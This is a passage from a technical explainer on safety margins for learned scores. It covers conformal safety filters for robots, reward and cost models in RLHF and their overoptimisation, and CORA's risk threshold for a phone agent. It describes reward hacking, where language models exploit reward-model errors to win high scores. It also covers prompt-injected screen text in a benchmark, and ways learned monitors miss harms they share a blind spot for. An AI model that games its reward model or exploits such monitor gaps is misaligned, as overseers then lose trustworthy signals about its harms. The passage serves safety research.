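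The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers the similarity score and not the safety value. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the threshold carries over from the score to the value if the value is exact. Subtracting a constant δ from every present score lowers each minimum, maximum and average in the Bellman equation by δ, so the solution falls by δ. One trained value can therefore be used with any threshold, whereas changing u_max in UNISafe requires retraining the value. For a learned value, Agrawal and colleagues have to assume that the errors are small.

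### Updating the margin at every step

Both methods fix their thresholds before the robot starts work. If the floor turns out to be more slippery than in the training data, neither threshold changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to keep adjusting a conformal margin, and tested it on stock-market volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. After each prediction, the method checks whether the error was within the margin and updates the miss rate it uses:

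α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

α is the long-run miss rate the engineer wants, α_t is the rate in use at step t, and err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The step size λ sets how fast the method reacts. A large λ adapts quickly but makes the margin jump about.

Huriot and colleagues built this rule into a latent safety filter and called the result Adaptive Conformal Filtering. A robot can't observe the true safety value of its last action, so the filter compares two estimates of it. The critic gives the action a score Q before the robot takes it. When the next image arrives, the filter calculates an updated score R from the discounted equation and the learned value of the new state. The error is max(0, Q − R), which is positive if the situation turned out worse than the critic predicted. The margin q is the (1 − α_t) quantile of all the errors so far.

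Suppose α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and α_t = 0.2, so about 80% of past errors are below q. If q is 0.5 and the critic scores an action at 2.0, the updated score should be at least 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

- If R is 1.2, the error is 0.8 and the bound fails. Then α_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16. The filter now uses the 84th percentile of past errors, and q might rise to 0.7.
- If R is 1.7, the error is 0.3 and the bound holds. Then α_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21. The filter uses the 79th percentile, and q might fall to 0.48.

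α_t falls by 0.04 each time the bound fails and rises by 0.01 each time it holds, so it stays level on average when the bound fails on one step in five.

The nominal policy continues only if its next action scores at least

q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ

ε is a small minimum value, and the last term removes the optimism that comes from mixing the present distance ℓ into a discounted score. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 10, the threshold is about 0.80 when q is 0.5 and 1.00 when q is 0.7. An action that scores 0.9 is therefore allowed before the failed step but blocked after it. Five failures in a row bring α_t from 0.2 to zero, which makes q infinite and puts the backup policy in control.

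### The long-run bound

Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T steps, the share of steps on which the bound fails differs from α by at most

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + λ) / (Tλ)

where α_1 is the starting value of α_t. For T = 1,000, λ = 0.05 and α_1 = 0.2, this is 0.85/50 = 0.017. With a target of 20%, the bound should fail on between 18.3% and 21.7% of the steps.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates shows that α_{T+1} equals α_1 plus λ times the sum of (α − err_t). When α_t is below zero, the margin is infinite and the bound can't fail, so α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the method always counts a failure, so α_t falls. α_t therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ, which rules out too many or too few failures, since either would push it out of that range.

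Only the upper limit clearly applies to Adaptive Conformal Filtering. When α_t exceeds 1, Huriot and colleagues set q to zero, and the bound can still hold. The upper limit still applies because it depends only on what happens when α_t is below zero, and for the same reason it can be tightened to 0.2 + (0.2 + 0.05)/50 = 20.5%.

The change has a drawback, because the published rule sets no upper limit on α_t. If the critic were pessimistic for 200 steps, α_t would rise from 0.2 to 2.2. If the floor then became slippery, it would take about 30 failures in a row to bring α_t back to 1, and q would stay at zero until then. Capping α_t at 1 would avoid this delay.

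### Fewer low values, and fewer goals

Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car has to reach a series of goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles. They gave each filter 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value falls below its limit, which is close to zero.

| Filter | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
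|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal policy) | 287 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44 | 416 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40 | 420 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.1, the adaptive filter had one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed one and used the backup policy only slightly more. It reached 31% fewer goals, but the totals were only 20 and 29, so the difference could be chance. Most of the loss in goals came from using any filter, since even the fixed threshold cut the number reached by 80% compared with no filter.

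Huriot and colleagues set the fixed threshold at only 0.01 because that gave the fixed filter the best balance between safety and reaching goals. They didn't test a fixed margin calibrated in advance, like those used on the simulated highway, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting the margin and how much came from using a wider one.

In a second test, a simpler car had to reach a goal five times while passing two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues disturbed its speed, its steering or both at every step. The speed could be anything from zero to twice the normal value. The table gives averages over 16 runs of roughly 600 steps each, with α = 0.2.

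| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive filter had the fewest unsafe steps every time, and the car reached all five goals in every run with every method. Its advantage over the other methods was smallest when both disturbances were present, although adapting should help most in that case.

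### A guarantee about the learned value

Neither table counts collisions. Both count a step as unsafe when its learned value is low, and a low value doesn't always lead to a crash, as Huriot and colleagues point out. More worryingly, a car can hit an obstacle while its learned value is still positive, and that step would not count as unsafe.

The guarantee has the same limitation, because R comes from the same learned value as Q. If the critic overrates a state and its successor by the same amount, the error between the two scores is close to zero and the margin stays narrow. The bound then holds on nearly every step, even if the robot is driving into a wall.

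A long-run average also doesn't protect any particular step. At α = 0.2, the bound may fail on 205 of the first 1,000 steps, and one of those failures could be fatal. The filter has the least information at the start, when its rules keep the backup policy in control for a few steps. The first finite margin is then based on about four errors. Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the margin over from one task to the next, which would help a robot that gets through its early tasks safely.

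The average also includes the steps under the backup policy. At α = 0.1 in CarGoal, the nominal policy was in control for about 537 of the 1,000 steps. If all of the roughly 100 permitted failures happened on those steps, the nominal policy's failure rate would be about 19%. Huriot and colleagues state that the limit α also holds in the long run for the nominal policy's steps alone, but this doesn't follow from their theorem.

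### Measuring the world model's error directly

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compared UNISafe and Adaptive Conformal Filtering on a simulated car that entered a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle with both methods. UNISafe's networks had all been trained on the same normal driving and their predictions stayed similar, so the uncertainty remained below its limit until the collision. The error in Adaptive Conformal Filtering stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the updated scores were no lower than the critic's predictions.

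Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder produces from the next real image. When the car slips, it travels further than predicted and the gap grows at once. They use the rule of Gibbs and Candès to turn recent gaps into a radius, search all latent states within that radius of the next prediction, and use the lowest safety value they find. Conformal calibration on whole runs sets an upper limit on the radius. In the slippery area, this filter switched early enough to avoid the obstacle.

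They also tested the methods on a physical arm that threw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received images ten frames old, or about two thirds of a second, their method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other methods. The search raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for the arm's 15 steps per second.

In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the world model's timing was wrong or its images were late. But it often classified the scene as unfamiliar and repeatedly handed control to the backup policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had more failures in those conditions but completed more tasks. Which filter is better depends on how bad a broken vase is compared with an unfinished task.

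Their guarantee covers prediction errors, not failures. At the settings for the globe task, it ensures with 95% confidence that the gap between predicted and observed latent states exceeds the radius on at most about 32% of 1,000 steps. It assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The method also depends on the encoder. If the encoder leaves the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze out of the latent state, the predicted and observed states can agree perfectly while the ball rolls towards the block.

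## Reward and cost models: margins that weaken under optimisation

The filters for cars and robots score an action and then allow it or replace it. Chatbot developers also use learned scores as a training target. A language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, including overrated ones. The average error in the scores therefore grows, and a margin that was wide enough at the start of training may be too narrow by the end.

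### Learning two scores from comparisons

A reward model learns from people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that they choose answer A over answer B with probability

σ(R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option with a reward 2 higher than the other's has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

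The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves them unchanged, so a reward of zero has no special meaning. This isn't a problem for helpfulness, where more is better. But a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, needs a meaningful zero for setting a threshold.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave the cost model such a zero. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their version trains separate models for helpfulness and harm. Annotators ranked the answers on both, and they also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless after checking 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and the cost model's training loss includes the term

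−log σ(s × C)

where C is the cost. A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so that the sign of the cost marks the predicted harm.

Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

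### The margin in Safe RLHF

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Training can't guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

The constant d is the safety margin, because the average cost must be −d or lower. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the second and third. Since the loss uses σ(C) as the probability of harm, a cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted risk of about 5%, compared with 50% at a cost of zero. These percentages are approximate, because the comparisons also affect the costs. Dai and colleagues choose d rather than calculate it from the cost model's errors.

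A multiplier λ enforces the limit. Training minimises

−(average of R) + λ × (average of C + d)

and λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Safety therefore gets more weight only when the model needs it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well.

*Safe RLHF* started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot released in 2023. Human annotators found 53.08% of its answers to the paper's test prompts harmful. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the figure was 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model much more helpful. Each round used new prompts, new labels and retrained reward and cost models, so these results don't show how much the margin contributed.

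### Why the best-scoring answer is usually overrated

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

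The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.77, and its score overestimates that quality by an average of 1.77.

On randomly chosen answers, 5% of errors exceed 1.645, so an engineer who measured them might use 1.645 as the margin. The last column shows how often the winner's error exceeds this margin.

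| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality | Average overestimate | Error above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 25% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 93% |

Every row uses the same reward model and differs only in how many answers are searched. With 100 answers, the margin already fails more than half the time.

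Calibrating the margin on selected answers instead of random ones would fix this. For the best of 100 answers, the margin would need to be about 3.05 to cover 95% of the errors. This margin is valid only for 100 samples from the same language model, and reinforcement learning changes the model at every update.

A cost model has the same problem with the sign reversed, because training under a cost limit favours answers whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose the limit is 0 and training stops at an average learned cost of −3, but the model underestimates these costs by 2 on average. The true average is then −1, so two thirds of the margin is gone.

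### When true quality falls

In this example, more searching always improves true quality, but by less than the score indicates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with real reward models, true quality can fall past some point while the score keeps rising. They call this overoptimisation.

Human labels are too expensive for such measurements, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by s, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. The gain in gold score followed

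- s × (α − β × s) for best-of-n sampling
- s × (α − β × log s) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. For best-of-n, the peak is at s = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 with about 150 samples per prompt and return to zero at around 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

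Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors true quality would always rise with the score. Either the errors have a different distribution, or optimisation leads to answers for which the score relates differently to true quality.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual way to keep a language model close to its starting point, worked no better than stopping training early. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also suffer from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

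The newest measurements concern how far optimisation can usefully go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The data term comes from a simple argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

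More data therefore brings slow gains, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter. In the experiments, √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, far more than a straight line or a square root of M did. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, since a lower limit gives up some of the possible gain and a higher one risks overoptimisation. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a language model against the reward.

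### Subtracting more where the reward models disagree

Subtracting the same margin from every score never changes which answer scores highest. To change that, the margin has to be larger for answers whose scores are less reliable. Conservative Q-learning does this by penalising actions that are rare in the data. For language models, the usual method is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score may be unreliable.

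*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose λ is 0.5 and five reward models score two answers as follows:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
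| Answer B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean picks answer A because a single model rates it very highly. The other two rules pick answer B.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and a larger model again supplied the true scores. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles beat single reward models by about 30%. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, the gain was about 75%. Using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation on these noisy labels, but using either of the two pessimistic rules did not.

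Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

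−β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the reward models' scores r, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. The first two terms of its series expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, answer A scores 2.22 under the full formula and 1.0 under this shortened version. A single unusually high score therefore lowers the result much more under the variance penalty than under the full formula.

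### Errors that every reward model shares

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more after a language model was optimised against one of them.

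Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Summaries became too short when the language model was rewarded for factual accuracy, and too long when it was rewarded for general quality.

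Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared error limits an ensemble. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

In the best-of-100 example, four reward models with independent errors would cut the expected overestimate from 1.77 to 0.56. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate would be 1.23, and even an unlimited number of models would reduce it only to 1.02. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements on real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

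They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by 1, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were better by 1 and the models made no error. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths test problems, and reward models picked one. At least one answer was correct on about 37% of the problems, but a panel of five reward models picked a correct answer on only 10%. The panel did slightly better than single reward models on average, and no more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean.

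### A safety test that can reject the model

Pessimistic scoring makes training more careful but doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test at the end. Their method starts from Safe RLHF and has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
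2. Train for helpfulness while keeping an inflated estimate of the cost below a threshold τ. The estimate is the average cost plus K times the standard deviation.
3. Run the trained model on the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is at or below τ, return the model. Otherwise, return no model.

The held-out bound comes from Student's t-test:

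average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m

where m is the number of held-out prompts and t depends on the confidence level. Suppose m = 4,000, the costs have a standard deviation of 10, and the permitted chance of returning an unsafe model is 10%. The margin is then about 1.28 × 10/√4,000 = 0.20. With τ = 0, a model with an average cost of −0.5 passes, because its bound is −0.3. A model with an average of −0.1 has a bound of +0.1, so the method returns nothing even though the measured average is on the safe side.

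The margin used in training, K, is wider than the one used in the test. It is four times the t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the held-out set. Because training checks the cost repeatedly on the same data, it can easily find a model that looks safe only on that data. The wider margin makes the model more likely to pass the test on new prompts.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned an unsafe model. As with the race car's 30 crash-free runs, the true rate of unsafe models could still be as high as 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Every candidate also passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches bad models.

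Chittepu and colleagues then compared their method with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, with one run at each.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| With the high-confidence constraint | met | met | met | met | met |

The extra caution did not make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 rated the high-confidence model's answer more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

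The main weakness is that the held-out test uses the same learned cost model as training. Passing it shows that the average score is low on new prompts, but not that the answers are harmless. If training has produced a type of harmful answer that the cost model rates as safe, the trained model can pass the test while giving such answers. The adaptive robot filter of Huriot and colleagues has a similar flaw, since it checks one learned value against another from the same source.

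Human labels on the held-out answers would remove this dependence. If people checked 300 answers and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 1%, however wrong the cost model was. This requires accurate labels and later prompts that resemble the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the prompts stay the same, and they acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

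A team that gets no model will probably train another and test it on the same held-out prompts. It then has to divide the permitted 10% among the attempts, just as Lin and Bansal's test needs a correction when an engineer tries many levels.

### Limiting the worst answers

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average cost can hide rare severe harm, because very low costs on harmless answers can offset high costs on harmful ones. Suppose the limit is −3. If 990 of a language model's 1,000 answers have a cost of −5 and the other 10 have a cost of +100, the average is −3.95 and the model passes. A model whose answers all cost −2.9 fails, although none of them is harmful.

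One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst share of outcomes. In the example, the CVaR for the worst 1% is +100. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied CVaR to rewards by training on the lowest-scoring share of answers to each prompt.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to costs with a method called RAD. RAD sorts the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. It adds up the differences at the positions where the new model's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a chosen minimum. Weights set how much each position matters, and the CVaR version counts only the answers with the highest costs.

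With equal weights, this rule can still miss a bad tail, because it subtracts nothing where the new model is worse. Suppose all of the reference model's answers have a cost of 0, while 99% of the new model's answers have a cost of −15 and 1% have a cost of +100. The total advantage is 14.85, which meets the minimum of 10 used in the experiments. The theory rules out such a tail only if the new model is no worse at any position that carries weight. According to the RAD study, this condition is typically almost met by the end of training.

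The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model. The CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before safety training. It was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, but its worst answers had much lower costs, so average cost and worst-case cost can rank models differently. Four other versions put extra weight on high-cost answers without ignoring the rest. Three of them were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and gave safe answers 96% of the time. The fourth, whose weights rose linearly, was less helpful and gave safe answers 94% of the time.

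The learned cost model determined which answers counted as safe. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%. Results across three training runs varied by more than that difference. Limiting the tail of a learned cost also can't help with severe harms that the cost model underrates, because answers containing those harms are not in the tail it measures.

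### Updating the scores during training

A reward or cost model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains overoptimisation as a distribution shift between those answers and the ones the current language model writes. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old answers is generally not the best for the new ones. Even unlimited data from the old distribution may then lead to the wrong language model.

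*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests DIAL as a response to this. DIAL keeps adapting the reward model to the language model's current answers during reinforcement learning. The language model improved faster on the true reward than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set.

Dai and colleagues updated their models less often, but before each round they collected new answers and human labels and retrained both models. The first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of its test answers as harmful or harmless. The second and third correctly classified 84.5% and 85.9%, each on new data from its own round. One likely reason for the drop is that the language model had stopped giving the most obviously harmful answers, which left more borderline cases to classify. The first cost model's accuracy would have been a poor basis for setting d in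 the later rounds.

After each round, the team could also update the margin by comparing the cost model's predictions with human labels on the latest answers and widening d if the predictions had become too optimistic. As with the highway filters, the new margin would change the cases it applies to, so the team would still have to check the final model.

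## A phone agent and a phishing filter: choosing which error to limit

A language model that operates a phone can send money or share a private photo with a single tap, and the user may not be able to undo it. Asking the user before every tap would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the system needs a rule for which actions the agent may run on its own. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets this rule with conformal risk control, which picks a threshold on a risk score that keeps an average loss below a chosen level. The loss comes from labels that record whether each action was harmful, so a limit on it can hold even if the risk score is poor, unlike a limit on the average of a learned cost.

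CORA leaves the agent unchanged. At each step, the agent looks at the screen and proposes a tap, a swipe or some text to type. A harm classifier called the Guardian gives this action a risk score s between 0 and 1. If s is at or below the threshold τ, the phone runs the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses among aborting, asking the user to confirm and making the agent reconsider.

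### Setting the threshold by hand

The loss for one action is

L(τ) = 1 if the action is harmful and s ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

An action that the Guardian stops has a loss of zero, even if it was harmless and the user wanted it. The calibration set has n labelled actions, and α is the budget for the average loss. CORA uses the largest τ for which

(1 + number of harmful actions with s ≤ τ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

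Suppose n = 19 and α = 10%. The left side is at most 10% if no more than one harmful action runs, because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10. Four of the 19 actions are harmful, with scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Of the 15 harmless actions, four score below 0.30, eight score between 0.30 and 0.55, and three score above 0.55. A second harmful action would run if the threshold reached 0.55, so the threshold goes just below that. The phone runs 13 actions, one of them harmful, and the Guardian stops six, three of them harmless.

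With α = 5%, no harmful action may run, so the threshold drops to just below 0.30 and only four actions run. With any smaller α, the agent can't do anything without asking, because the "1 +" alone contributes 1/20, or 5%.

That extra 1 stands for the next action, whose label nobody knows yet. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the guarantee by imagining an engineer who knows that label and sets the threshold so that the average loss over all 20 actions is at most 10%. If the actions are exchangeable, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the new one, so the new action's expected loss is also at most 10%. The real threshold is never higher than the imagined engineer's, because it is set as if the new action had the worst possible loss. Lowering the threshold can't increase the loss, so the bound holds for the real threshold too.

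When the limit α sets the threshold, the average loss stays close to that limit. For independent cases with continuous scores, it is at least α − 2/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the method on losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a polyp's pixels that a medical image model misses. With a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this guarantee, like the earlier conformal guarantees, holds on average over calibration sets as well as new cases.

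### How often the phone agent has to stop

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 1,075 held-out actions with a budget of 5%. Calibration set the threshold at 0.952. At that threshold, the Guardian stopped 10.05% of the actions, and the harmful actions it let run made up 2.42% of the total. Hand-picked thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also met the budget, stopping 11% to 14% of the actions with harm rates of 0.56% to 1.86%.

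The calibrated threshold interrupts the user less because it lets through more of the harmful actions that the budget allows. It let the phone run 45 more actions than a threshold of 0.5 did, and 20 of those were harmful. A user who worries about payments might prefer the extra interruptions, but would have to ask for a smaller budget to get them.

In another experiment with the same threshold, the harm rate was 5.67%, over the budget. This experiment compared different versions of the Diagnostician, so the rate may include actions that the Diagnostician released after the Guardian had stopped them. If so, the Diagnostician released 36 actions, and 35 of them were harmful. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold, so it does not hold if a second model can overrule the Guardian.

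Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless tasks. In a third of the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent is likely to make a dangerous mistake. People wrote these tasks separately from the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

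On the harmful tasks, harmful steps that ran made up 4.37% of all steps for the AutoGLM agent with CORA and 3.58% without it. But the agent ran 80% of the steps with CORA and only 44% without it. As a share of the steps that ran, harmful ones were less common with CORA, at 5.34% compared with 6.42%. Both comparisons are rough because some of the published figures contradict their definitions. For GPT-5 mini, harmful steps that ran are listed as 0.40% of all steps but only 0.34% of the steps that ran, and the second share can't be smaller than the first.

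CORA called the Diagnostician on 19.23% of steps in the harmful tasks and 0.42% in the harmless ones. It was much less selective on MobileRisk, a public benchmark, where it caught 76% of the risky cases but also raised a false alarm on 54% of the safe ones. AutoGLM alone caught 44%, with false alarms on 26%. The budget limits harm but not interruptions, so a high false-alarm rate doesn't violate it.

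### A share of what?

At α = 0.01, the formula keeps the number of harmful actions that run at or below 1% of all proposed actions, including those the Guardian stops. Feng and colleagues say instead that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

This makes a big difference when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,999 calibration actions are harmful, or 0.5%. Even with τ = 1, where everything runs, the left side of the formula is 11/2,000 = 0.55%, which is below the 1% budget. The method therefore sets the threshold at 1, and the Guardian never stops anything. The guarantee still holds, but if harmful actions later become ten times as common, harmful actions that run will make up about 5% of all actions, five times the budget.

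The next table shows three ways of handling 10,000 proposed actions, 50 of them harmful.

| Actions run | Harmful actions run | Share of all actions | Share of run actions | Share of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 9,760 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 20% |

All three rows meet a 1% budget on all actions, even though no harm is stopped in the top row and one in ten actions run in the bottom row is harmful.

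An engineer who wants to stop most harmful actions should limit the figure in the last column. If 0.5% of actions are harmful, keeping that figure to 5% with CORA's formula would take a budget of 0.5% × 5% = 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration actions. The right budget would also change whenever harmful actions became more or less common. Calibrating only on harmful actions avoids this.

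A user deciding whether to trust the phone to act unsupervised cares more about the error rate among the actions it runs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates this rate by dividing the loss averaged over all cases by the share of cases accepted.

Conformal risk control can't limit this share directly, because a stricter threshold can increase it. In the set of 19 actions, 13 run at a threshold just below 0.55, and one of them (7.7%) is harmful. Tightening the threshold to 0.30 leaves five running, and one of them (20%) is harmful. The method's proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget.

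*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a correction that resamples the calibration set to estimate how much the loss depends on any single calibration case, then subtracts that amount from the budget. In a test with 1,000 labelled photos, an image classifier had to be right on 90% of the photos it chose to label. The correction was only 0.6 percentage points, but it raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. Learn Then Test also met the target but labelled fewer photos. No one has yet proved that the resampled estimate is reliable. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a requirement on the share of cases accepted, so that a system can't meet its risk limit by accepting almost nothing.

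Users may also think in tasks rather than single actions. With CORA, a task took 110 seconds on average and a step about 21, so a typical task had about five steps. A 5% budget per action then allows a harmful action in up to about a quarter of tasks.

### Limiting false alarms instead

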